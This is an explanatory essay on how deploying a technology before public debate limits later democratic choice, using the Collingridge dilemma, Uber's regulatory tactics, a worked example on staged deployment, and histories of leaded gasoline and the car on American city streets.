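# Mass adoption before public debate: how deploying a technology first limits later democratic choice

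## How early adoption can limit later public choice

Mass adoption before public debate occurs when a technology reaches most of a population before any public body has decided whether, or on what terms, people should use it. Critics have said this happened with leaded gasoline, the automobile, social media and AI chatbots. Most new products reach the market without a public decision, and usually nobody objects. Early mass adoption becomes a political problem when a technology also affects people who never chose it and proves hard to withdraw.

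The result is usually called a fait accompli, a situation that someone has already brought about by the time others get to decide on it, so that refusing means undoing something. A town council that refuses a proposed bridge only disappoints the builder, but if the bridge already carries traffic, the council has to close a road. The difference is the reversal cost, meaning how difficult and expensive it would be for a society to withdraw or substantially change a technology at a given level of adoption. A society is in lock-in when investments, habits, laws or other users have made leaving a technology harder or more expensive than refusing it would have been.

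People who complain of a fait accompli may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that no debate took place, which is often false. The United States held a national inquiry into leaded gasoline, and Cincinnati voters decided a referendum on speed limiters for cars. The second is that the debate came too late. Testing this requires comparing how hard adoption was to reverse at the time of the debate with how hard it would have been some years earlier, and asking whether anyone knew enough in those earlier years to object. The third is that adoption had already changed the terms of the debate. Even when a hearing is prompt and a vote is free, the product's users may already form a bloc, its seller may have revenue to spend on persuasion, and the question may have changed from whether to allow the product to whether to take it away.

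### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the standard account of this timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its effects are still unknown, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have altered its design and use, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in the fuel. Seventy years later the effects were obvious, but few people could do much about them.

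Collingridge thought people should prefer decisions about new technologies that are cheap to correct, because they decide in ignorance and will make mistakes. He did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage, which they can remove at little expense. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its control cost. Where nobody can estimate the control cost beforehand, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs. He also named warning signs, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

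Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money. Deciding how much to spend on it requires at least a rough forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, and Collingridge said nobody has such a forecast. In 1908, for example, no one could have priced a programme to monitor exhaust fumes. A less flexible course may also be more reasonable when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS cure. Croy ends with a weaker rule that some of the options under development should be easy to correct. This seems right, and it means that any numerical case for caution has to assume something about the chance of harm.

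Other critics doubt that the dilemma is as hard to escape as it looks. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace it to assumptions about time, knowledge and power, including the idea that control comes from outside actors such as politicians. Researchers who help set a project's aims can shape it from within. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, uses the record of environmental regulation to argue that new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A regulator can know what a new engine's exhaust will do without understanding the engine. Governments did clean up cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Parson counts this as success only if nature suffers no sudden or irreversible damage in the meantime.

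Parson also says the dilemma is most severe when the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, when the harm depends on how people use the technology, and when the technology is hard to define. His examples include smartphones and social media for the second condition and artificial intelligence for the third. These technologies are not much like the large, capital-heavy projects that worried Collingridge. An app can be hard to withdraw even though its users need no special infrastructure, so physical infrastructure cannot be the only cause of lock-in.

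### Five ways adoption raises the cost of reversal

Investment is the most visible way early adoption limits later choice. The existing plant still works, while someone would have to pay for its replacement. The money already spent should not, strictly, affect the decision, because it is gone whether or not the technology stays. Technologies also come to rely on one another, so that changing one means changing many, which Collingridge called entrenchment.

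Dependence on other users makes a technology hard to give up even where nobody has built anything around it. A person who gives up the telephone can no longer call the people who kept theirs, so the more people stay, the more that person loses by leaving alone. A rule that requires everyone to switch at once prevents much of this loss, but only if nearly everyone complies.

Habit is the way people rearrange their lives around what is available. Collingridge's account of electricity planning, which Genus and Stirling call the "hedging circle", shows how habit and investment reinforce each other. Planners expect demand to grow and build generously for it. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more electricity, so the forecast looks correct. The planners then have a reason to build again, and a smaller or more varied system seems to risk shortages.

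Adoption also creates organised interests. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly. The firms, workers and customers who gain are aware of it and have reason to defend the product, but the people it will harm often do not know they will be affected. Expert opinion can also favour the product. Collingridge's example is Robert Kehoe, the leading American authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings came to set a mistaken threshold for safe exposure.

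Finally, early adoption adds to the burden of proof on those who object to a technology. Medical researchers need informed volunteers and a good reason to expect benefit before they try a new therapy on anyone. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* asks why innovations with equally unknown hazards should escape such scrutiny. In the United States, Parson notes, research and products may go ahead unless someone shows a compelling reason to stop them. Adoption makes this existing presumption harder to overcome, because objectors must now justify taking something away from people who use it, and because sincere scientific doubt about a newly found harm mixes with the arguments of those who would lose from regulation.

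### Uber and regulatory entrepreneurship

A company can deliberately make adoption of its technology harder to reverse. Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) uses its title term for entering a market with a plan that relies heavily on new or altered laws. In the form relevant here, a firm grows in a legally doubtful area and then uses its customers to get the law changed. The paper's main example is Uber, which matches passengers with drivers through an app and takes a share of the fare. Most large American cities regulated taxis closely, often with a fixed number of licences, and Uber's legality was questionable at best.

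Their 2016 draft describes how Uber used this method in city after city. In San Francisco, its first market, Uber reportedly ignored an order to stop. It cut fares, sometimes enough to subsidize rides, because a large customer base had political as well as commercial value. The aim was to become "too big to ban" before regulators could act. When they did act, Uber asked its users for help. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered it to stop operating, the company sent customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds wrote in. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone.

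In 2015, New York mayor Bill de Blasio proposed capping the growth of ride-hailing services. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users the twenty-five-minute wait Uber said they would face under the cap, then led them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days and dropped the plan. Pollman and Barry wrote that Uber had won "at least for the time being", and in 2018 the city did cap new licences for ride-hailing vehicles.

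There was loud debate, but one side could reach every user by telephone, and a refusal would have taken away a service that voters already had. It is less clear whether that made the outcome worse. Pollman and Barry point out that licensing rules can benefit a small group at a cost the public hardly notices, and that a company with a reason to fight such rules may do the public a service. They add that these companies seek profit and will generally press for whatever suits them. A later law review article, *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), is more favourable and finds that such conduct offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter studied Uber in cities, state legislatures and courts, and concluded that its politics fitted none of the existing models of regulation.

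### A worked example of staged deployment

Collingridge's advice points towards staged deployment, which means releasing a technology in steps to limited users, places or uses, and deciding between steps whether to continue. OpenAI's "iterative deployment" borrows the idea of learning in steps. The company releases successive AI systems to the public so that it and society can learn from each, but this does not necessarily limit who gets access. A calculation with invented numbers shows when staging is worthwhile.

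Suppose a product will be in use for ten years. Full adoption gives society a gain of 10 each year if the product is harmless and a loss of 30 each year if it is harmful. Any harm becomes visible after three years, and undoing full adoption brings a one-time loss of 250.

Under full release, a harmless product yields 100 over the ten years. A harmful one has caused a loss of 90 by the time anyone can see the harm, and will cause a further loss of 210 over the remaining seven years. Withdrawing it would cause a loss of 250, so a society that weighs only future losses will keep the product even though it knows about the harm, and even if no one is corrupt. The total is then −300.

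Now suppose that only a tenth of the population gets the product for the first three years, that its benefits and harms are a tenth as large, and that stopping at that stage causes a loss of 5. A harmless product produces a gain of 3 during the trial and 70 afterwards. A harmful one causes a loss of 9 during the trial, and stopping it adds a loss of 5.

| | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value at a 20% chance of harm |
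|---|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| 10% release for three years, then a decision | +73 | −14 | +55.6 |

Staging loses 27 by delaying full release if the product is harmless, and avoids a loss of 286 if it is harmful. The two policies have equal expected value when the chance of harm is about 8.6%. Below that, full release is better, so the example doesn't justify staging every release.

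The result depends heavily on the reversal cost. If undoing full adoption cost less than 32, a society facing the same 20% chance of harm would do better to release the product to everyone and withdraw it if it proved harmful. The result also assumes that a small trial reveals the harm. Some harms are too rare to show up among a tenth of the population, and others, such as traffic congestion, arise only when most people take part. A trial that revealed nothing would be worth 14.6, less than immediate full release, because it would delay the benefits without preventing the harm. With these numbers, though, a trial is the better policy if it has at least a 14% chance of detecting the harm.

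The sum measures welfare. It does not measure whether anyone had the right to run the trial, or to decide on its result.

### Legitimacy from procedure and from results

A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it, because of how it was made, what it achieves, or both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010, revised 2023) describes the main positions. Pure proceduralists hold that only the procedure matters, such as whether everyone affected could take part as an equal. Instrumentalists think only the quality of the outcome matters, and that democracy is necessary only if it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. Many philosophers hold mixed views.

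A company that runs the 10% trial and decides whether to continue, all on its own authority, may spare the public a great deal of harm. The results then give its decision some claim to legitimacy, but the procedure gives it hardly any. The reverse is true when a city's residents vote, after a fair hearing, to admit a product that later injures them. Staging can improve both results and procedure because it sets a date when refusal is still easy, but somebody has to give a public body the power to refuse on that date. Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge for urging continuing debate without saying who counts as affected or how those people would gain any influence.

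The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An authority is legitimate in the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, if people believe it is, and in the normative sense if it meets some standard of justification. Wide use of a product is at most weak evidence that people believe an authority is legitimate, and it doesn't show whether the authority is justified unless one accepts the argument that adoption is a form of consent.

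Four questions make the cases comparable:

- What was known at launch? This covers what the seller knew, what independent scientists knew, and what anyone could have found out with a modest effort. If nobody could have known of the harm, the case is a true Collingridge dilemma. If somebody did know, the trouble lay in who was listening.
- Who could refuse? Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a useful scale. At the bottom a company or government decides alone. On the next step a public process gives advice, and on the one after that it drafts a decision which the authority may still veto. Only from the fourth step is the public's decision binding, so a consultation, however well run, is not a power to refuse.
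- What made reversal costly? The five mechanisms call for different remedies. Compensation may answer sunk investment, for example, but it does little for people who depend on one another's continued use.
- What did reversal take? Where policy changed course, the answer may be a cheap substitute, a court ruling, a vote or several decades of accumulated evidence. It may also be a partial change, in which the technology stays and the terms of its use improve.

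## Leaded gasoline in the United States, 1921 to 1996

From about 1930 to 1976, roughly 90% of American gasoline contained tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound that prevents engine knock. Knock is the rattle made when fuel burns too violently in the cylinder. It kept engineers from compressing the fuel and air more tightly to get more work from each gallon. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (GM), and his assistant Thomas Midgley spent years looking for an additive to prevent it. On 9 December 1921, researchers at their laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead per gallon worked.

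Gasoline needed about 3% iodine or 2% aniline to stop engine knock, but only about 0.08% tetraethyl lead, which added about a penny to the cost of a gallon. In March 1923 Midgley calculated that leaded fuel could take a fifth of the gasoline market and earn about $36 million a year.

### Warnings before the first sale

Physicians already knew that lead was one of the most common industrial poisons. *Ethyl*, a history of the product (Kovarik 2005), lists scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale who warned GM privately. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for many years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked about a possible "serious menace to public health", Midgley replied in December 1922 that GM had thought very seriously about the problem, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

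A filling station in Dayton began selling leaded gasoline about a month later, on 1 February 1923. Midgley later told Ohio officials that his staff had investigated both acute and chronic poisoning for a considerable time before that date, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). That claim is hard to reconcile with his letter.

GM approached outside researchers. In March 1922 it wrote to Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and expert on poison gases, but he wanted more freedom and money than the company offered. GM turned instead to the federal Bureau of Mines, which agreed to let GM control the results of the bureau's animal experiments and when they were released.

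### The refinery deaths and the halt in sales

The first people to die were the workers who made the concentrated compound. Kovarik counts seven deaths at plants in Dayton and southern New Jersey between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. Outsiders took these deaths for unconnected accidents. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey became delirious and violent, and five of them died within a week. Two months earlier, Standard Oil and GM had formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive.

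The Bureau of Mines published its findings on 31 October and called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial disease, objected that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect in them. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. New York State banned only the concentrated fluid, so a driver who bought leaded gasoline legally in Buffalo could break the law by driving into New York City with it.

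Ethyl stopped selling the additive on 5 May 1925, two weeks before a conference that the Surgeon General had called. Leaded gasoline was not yet in mass use. Americans had bought about 300 million gallons of it in 27 months, which was about nine days' supply at the rate Kettering expected for 1925, 12 billion gallons a year. Even in Dayton and Cincinnati, where it had been on sale longest, it had never passed 5% of gasoline sales. Carmakers had not yet redesigned their engines around it, and drivers could go back to ordinary gasoline.

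### The conference of 20 May 1925

More than 100 people from industry, government, medicine and the unions met in Washington for one day. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming told them that no federal law let him control the shipment of tetraethyl lead between states, even if it proved harmful. Henderson thought this lack of authority mattered far more than the question of lead itself. He said the Surgeon General could neither permit nor forbid the product, and could not spend public money on an investigation without a special act of Congress. If gasoline had been a food, federal officials would have had full authority over it. Henderson proposed a law giving some federal body the power at least to investigate and advise on dangerous substances other than food. The conference left his proposal out of its final resolution.

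Each side wanted the other to carry the burden of proof. Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who worked for Ethyl, promised sales would stop as soon as anyone showed an actual hazard, but said industry should not throw away such a useful material because of "opinions". Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might let a gallon of fuel go 50% further. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted any possibly dangerous new chemical to be proved harmless before it was sold to the public.

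Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all the country's gasoline would scatter 50,000 tons of lead over the United States each year. He wasn't certain this would poison anyone, but thought somebody should first prove that it wouldn't. The amount of lead in American gasoline peaked in 1973 at about 200,000 tons.

City health officers supplied the most reassuring evidence. In Detroit, they interviewed 170 men who had handled leaded gasoline or the concentrate for an average of 11 months, and found no illness they could blame on it. Eleven Ohio cities also reported no ill health. David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, gave such reports little weight. He said that for every worker with recognisable lead poisoning, many more have vague complaints, such as anaemia or stomach trouble, that doctors easily overlook. He thought there was a definite hazard, but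 that only long, careful studies could establish its size.

The delegates came close to demanding that sales stay suspended, as Emerson and New York State's health commissioner, Matthias Nicoll, proposed. Ethyl's E. W. Webb complained that the proposal implied a threat, since the company had stopped sales voluntarily, and Howard objected to it "most strenuously". The final resolution only endorsed Ethyl's temporary suspension as wise, which left the company to decide when to resume sales. It also asked for a report from seven experts, if possible by 1 January. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau persuaded the conference to add that public money should pay for the whole investigation and that a second conference, with labour represented, should hear the results.

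### The 1926 study and its warning

The committee had about seven months, so it looked for people who were already using the fuel. The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) describes how J. P. Leake, a federal surgeon, and his colleagues examined 252 men in the autumn of 1925. Only the physician who took each man's work history knew which fuel the man had used. The other examiners tested muscle strength, measured lead in the faeces and counted "stippled" red blood cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead.

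| Group | Men | Work | Exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Drivers | Ordinary gasoline | Small amounts of lead; 12% had stippled cells |
| B | 77 | Drivers | Leaded gasoline | Practically the same as group A |
| C | 21 | Garage and fuel workers | Ordinary gasoline | Slightly more lead than the drivers |
| D | 57 | Garage and fuel workers | Leaded gasoline | More lead than group C, but no detectable symptoms |
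| E | 61 | Workers in two other plants | Heavy lead dust | Over 90% had stippled cells; some had clear symptoms |

The men in groups B and D had used or handled leaded gasoline for about two years. The committee's seven members, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), concluded in the same bulletin that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting it, provided that the states regulated its distribution and use. They acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time, and that widespread use might create a greater hazard under very different conditions. They also warned that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause poisoning or less obvious chronic disease, and wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse".

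The study was careful for its time, but it could not have detected the harm that later turned out to matter most. The doctors found no definite poisoning among the 134 men in groups B and D. If the true rate of poisoning is *p*, the chance of seeing no case among 134 men is (1 − *p*)^134, which falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 2.2%, so the result was compatible with a poisoning rate of one in fifty among such workers. The study also took place where at least 95% of the gasoline sold was unleaded, so nobody in it had breathed the air that general use would produce.

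Reid Hunt, a Harvard pharmacologist on the committee who had earlier warned GM, tried to estimate the public's exposure. He relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, which found only 30% of the lead in the exhaust and inferred that the rest had stayed in the engine. When independent researchers measured city air in the 1960s, they found far more lead than he had estimated.

The committee also examined no women or children. A child who loses a few IQ points has no symptom visible to a doctor, and only a comparison of large groups will show the loss. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so researchers need about 390 children with years of exposure and 390 unexposed children to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. A seven-month trial could not have provided that comparison. General use would also make the comparison harder every year, because fewer children would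 remain unexposed.

### Kehoe's threshold and the end of independent research

The second conference adopted the report unanimously on 19 January 1926. That September, *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), an article in the communist *Daily Worker*, described large signs at Standard Oil filling stations announcing the product's return. Sparks wrote sarcastically, "They had an investigation and now everything is sitting pretty".

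The committee had urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue the work, but Kovarik found that independent research stalled for the next forty years. No one was required to fund it. The Public Health Service could draft regulations for the states to adopt, but it had no power over the product, and the companies did not need new findings to keep selling. *'Gift of God'* (1985), by the historians Rosner and Markowitz, adds that public health officials and scientists were pressured to play down the hazards to protect the growing oil and car industries.

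The lead industry paid for research instead, and Kehoe ran it. He was at the same time a professor at the University of Cincinnati, director of its Kettering Laboratory and medical director of Ethyl. He held that people naturally absorb lead, that the body has ways of coping with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public's exposure was far below that threshold.

Kehoe's theory grew out of a result he presented at the 1925 conference. He had found lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded gasoline. Edsall attributed this to a technical error or an overlooked exposure. Aub noted that he had tested bones from 26 people after amputations and found no lead in 19 of them. The 1926 study gave Kehoe some support, because government chemists found small amounts of lead in laboratory workers with no known exposure. Kehoe was right that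 lead was common in people, but that doesn't make it natural or harmless, since industry could have contaminated everyone.

To find the threshold, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months or sometimes years. He set it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which noticeable symptoms would appear. Under that standard, a person without visible symptoms counted as unharmed, and critics had to prove otherwise, which few had the means to do. One health official later called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for a single small group to do all the work. In 1943 Randolph Byers found behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead industry representatives offered him research support. When he refused it, they threatened to sue, and his research on the subject did not continue.

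### The dispute over alternatives

Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could stop engine knock. Hamilton told Kettering there were "thousands of things better". Historians still disagree about how much choice there was.

Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, used GM laboratory files that became public in 1991. Midgley and Kettering had patented a blend of half benzene and half gasoline. They had also closely studied ethyl alcohol (ethanol), which Midgley called "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 internal memo. A blend with 10% to 20% ethanol prevented knock as well as lead did, and drivers in many other countries already used such blends. At first GM wanted lead partly to prepare for a switch to alcohol. If oil ran out, as geologists then feared, engines built for higher compression could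 switch more easily. The company lost interest in that plan when new oil fields opened and lead proved very profitable.

Other historians have treated lead as the answer to a real technical problem. Rosner and Markowitz, both critics of the industry, wrote that it made the modern car possible. Stuart Leslie wrote in his 1983 biography of Kettering that Kettering's team considered alcohol only briefly before abandoning it as a "will o' the wisp". A 1986 toxicology textbook still maintained that nobody had found a cost-effective substitute.

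Kovarik's evidence shows that the public claim was false and that the men who made it knew this. Howard told the 1925 conference that benzene blends made up 70% of Baltimore's motor fuel in 1923, though he also pointed out that benzene is a cumulative poison. Ethanol was much safer, but a 10% blend would have required 1.2 billion gallons of it a year at 1925 levels of consumption. Ford told a committee member that ethanol could cost as little as 10 cents a gallon, but Ford was GM's competitor, and nobody had shown that American distillers could produce so much at that price. It is fair to conclude that officials could have refused lead without giving up the car, though perhaps with lower fuel economy or higher costs for the first few years.

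### How the lead came out

The challenge to Kehoe came from outside his field, from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. While measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, Patterson found that lead from the air, clothing and his own hair contaminated his samples. After learning to exclude it, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level. In a 1965 paper, he reported that the northern hemisphere's atmosphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it so that others could refute it. Patterson lost research funding, but later measurements of polar ice and ocean sediment supported his findings.

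His findings were only part of the reason lead was removed from gasoline. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three other kinds of exhaust pollution by 90%, and GM chose to do it with catalytic converters. Lead ruins the platinum surfaces inside them, so GM, which had introduced leaded gasoline but sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed filling stations to sell unleaded.

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce the average lead content of their gasoline in steps, from about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and other manufacturers sued. In the winter of 1974–75 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision by five to four in March 1976, holding that Congress had meant the law to be precautionary and that the EPA could act without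 proof of actual harm. This standard was close to what Emerson had asked for in 1925, though Kovarik reports that none of the lawyers in the case knew about the earlier controversy.

The best-known evidence about children did not come until 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported that Massachusetts schoolchildren with high levels of lead in their milk teeth did worse on IQ tests and in class, even after allowing for family background. Milk teeth record exposure over years better than a blood sample does. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but two official inquiries cleared Needleman.

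By 1985 unleaded fuel had 60% of the market. That July the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.5, and to 0.1 the following January. In the agency's analysis justifying the cuts, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985), Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues estimated the extra cost to refiners at about $600 million for 1986 and the benefits at about $7.8 billion, in 1983 dollars. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adult men, the newest and most disputed part of the evidence. Without that part, the benefits were $1.9 billion, about three times the cost. Nearly half of that came from lower car maintenance costs, because lead corrodes engines and exhaust systems.

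Reversal might have cost more in 1965. In the decade before the EPA's cut, refiners had added equipment to make unleaded fuel, filling stations had installed separate pumps, and motorists had replaced most of the older cars. The EPA also let refiners trade lead allowances, so those that could cut lead cheaply did so first. It still allowed 0.1 grams of lead a gallon in leaded fuel because some old engines relied on lead to protect their valves.

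Congress banned the remaining sales for road vehicles from 1 January 1996, when leaded fuel was under 1% of the market. The average blood lead level of children under six had fallen from about 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the 1970s to 3.6, though manufacturers had also taken lead out of food cans and house paint. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

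### Estimates of the harm

In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a combined 824 million points, an average of about 2.6 points per person and nearly 6 for people born in the late 1960s. They used national surveys of blood lead, which began in 1976, and inferred children's levels in earlier years from national leaded gasoline use. They then applied the relationship between childhood blood lead and IQ that other researchers had found.

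The total is therefore an estimate from a model rather than a direct measurement of the loss. It is least certain for people who grew up before the surveys began. Blood tests also pick up lead from paint, pipes and food, so gasoline did not cause all of the loss. The general scale is still credible, because blood lead fell steeply as leaded gasoline disappeared and studies in several countries have linked low levels of lead to lower IQ. Most individuals would barely notice a loss of two or three points, but when a whole population's scores shift downwards, many more people score low enough to need special help at school.

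In 2024 the same three researchers applied the method to mental health in *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population over the past 75 years*. They estimated that leaded gasoline had caused 151 million additional cases of mental disorder by 2015, with the largest effects in people born between 1966 and 1986. One person can account for several cases. This estimate is weaker than the one for IQ because it takes the link between lead and psychiatric symptoms in a single group of several hundred New Zealanders and applies it to the whole American population. Lead exposure in that group had little to do with social class, which removes one common source of error, but other differences between the participants could still explain part of the link.

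### Fait accompli or failed inquiry

In May 1925 the United States could still have rejected leaded gasoline. It had a tiny share of the market, its makers had already withdrawn it, and existing cars ran without it. Experts also knew enough to object. They could not have predicted the loss of IQ, but Edsall, Aub and Hamilton all understood that lead accumulates in the body and that its effects are easy to miss. Leaded gasoline is therefore a poor example of the Collingridge dilemma.

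The inquiry failed because the people who ran it could not act on their own doubts. Cities and states could ban leaded gasoline, and some had. But their health officers asked for a national opinion, which left the question to the Surgeon General, who could only advise. His committee had months to answer a question that needed decades of study, so it gave a provisional answer, which the companies could treat as permanent.

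Early adoption still affected the result. After two years of sales, thousands of customers had shown no obvious symptoms, and Howard could present this as a "100 per cent record". If the companies had needed permission before the first sale, they would have had no such record. Leaded gasoline became hard to abandon only later, after refiners and carmakers had built their products around lead and Kehoe's laboratory had become the main authority on its safety.

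A sunset clause, which ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it, would have suited the committee's conclusion better. Ethyl would have had to return with new evidence after five or ten years, and Congress would have had a reason to pay for independent research. Such a review might still have missed the effect on children's intelligence, because the reviewers would probably have accepted Kehoe's threshold too. But chemists could have measured lead in street air and compared it with Hunt's estimate long before the 1960s.

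## Automobiles on American city streets, 1915 to 1930

Around 1925, American cities were settling a dispute over the place of cars on their streets. Until then a city street had been something like a park, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct other people. Adults crossed wherever they liked, vendors sold from pushcarts and children played in the roadway. By 1930 most Americans accepted, gladly or not, that busy streets were chiefly for motor vehicles. Peter Norton, in *Street Rivals* (2007), argues that motor clubs, car dealers and manufacturers deliberately brought about this change. Other historians think it happened because most people wanted to drive.

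### The street before the car

The law favoured people on foot. *A history of “jaywalking”* (2009) quotes a 1926 report by the traffic consultant Miller McClintock, which described an old common-law rule that "all persons have an equal right in the highway" and must take care not to injure one another. Driving had a weaker legal standing. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton cites a New York traffic judge who explained in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw. In 1921, an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that told pedestrians where and how to cross.

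Juries also sided against drivers. A safety expert complained in 1923 that the average juror made the car owner pay, whoever had caused the accident. That year, the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wrote that when a driver killed a child who had darted into traffic, a plea of unavoidable accident was "the perjury of a murderer". The University of Virginia quotes the phrase from Norton's research.

Everyone could see the deaths cars caused, though Collingridge was right that nobody could foresee the smog. According to census figures in The Oregon Statesman (1924), motor accidents killed 14.9 of every 100,000 people in 1923, up from 10.4 three years before. Norton estimated for the University of Virginia (2006) that traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929. About three-quarters of them were pedestrians, and half of those pedestrians were under 18.

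Most people thought the remedy was to restrict cars. Streetsblog NYC's *Q&A With Peter Norton* describes the aim as making streets safe from cars rather than safe for them. Legislators set speed limits at about the pace of a horse. The median state limit in cities was 10 miles an hour in 1906, and by 1919 Indiana had raised its limit only from 8 to 10. Police could hardly enforce such limits, so some reformers wanted cars fitted with governors, devices that would stop them from exceeding a set speed. When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs in 1926, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them.

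### The Cincinnati vote on speed governors

In 1917 Cincinnati tried a compromise. It limited cars to 8 miles an hour downtown and 15 in residential districts, and told pedestrians to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. Drivers mostly ignored the speed limits. In June 1922, according to Cincinnati Magazine, a committee announced a petition for an ordinance that would require a governor on every car operating in the city. The governor would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour, and the police would seal it against tampering.

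An attorney, Eli Frankenstein, chaired the committee. Its other members were two railroad employees, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. Walter Pentlarge, who made barrel stoppers and lived in the suburb of Wyoming, provided all its money. He had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. Nobody recorded why he funded the committee, or whether the railroad employees worried more about safety or about losing passengers to cars.

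The opposition extended well beyond the car trade to the Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council (the city's federation of unions). Real estate agents predicted that property values would collapse, and insurers predicted higher rates. Congressman Alfred Allen expected the courts to find the ordinance unreasonable. Opponents also pointed out that drivers in the hilly city could shift into neutral and coast downhill at any speed. Supporters bought quarter-page advertisements telling voters that the measure might save their children's lives, while opponents bought full-page advertisements.

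| November 1923 | For governors | Against governors |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $1,392.66 | $7,365.50 |
| Donors | 1 | About 2,200 |
| Votes | 14,012 (13%) | 92,427 (87%) |
| Money per vote received | 9.9 cents | 8.0 cents |

This result is surprising because the petition reportedly had so many signatures. Norton's article reports that 42,000 people signed, more than a tenth of the city's population, and he gives the same number in Zeringue (2008), where he describes page 99 of his book *Fighting Traffic*. He was more guarded in the 99% Invisible radio documentary *The Modern Moloch*, where he spoke of 40,000 signatures and added, "Can't swear that they were all real people".

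If the 42,000 signatures were genuine and came from different people, at least 28,000 signers did not vote for the ordinance. Some may not have been registered or may have stayed home. Others may have signed to get the question on the ballot before making up their minds. Well over a year passed between the committee's announcement and the vote, so the opposing campaign also had time to persuade people.

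However, the gap does not prove that money defeated a majority. If every signer had voted yes, the ordinance would still have lost by at least 22,000 votes. Some people who never signed may also have supported it at first, so the petition may undercount early support. But to reverse the result, the opponents' campaign would have had to change the minds of about 39,000 people, more than two in five of those who voted no. Opponents outspent supporters by more than five to one, but they had thousands of small donors, who gave an average of $3.35 each.

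Speed limiters returned to American politics a century later, in a narrower proposal. Streetsblog NYC reported in January 2026 that Governor Kathy Hochul would propose requiring them only for New York City drivers with a record of excessive speeding.

### The campaign to redefine the street

The car trade won the Cincinnati vote but was badly frightened, and Norton dates its organised effort to change public opinion from then. The clubs, dealers and manufacturers, who had begun to call themselves "motordom", concluded that they could not keep fighting one restriction after another while most people regarded the car as an intruder. They needed to convince people that cars belonged in the street and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

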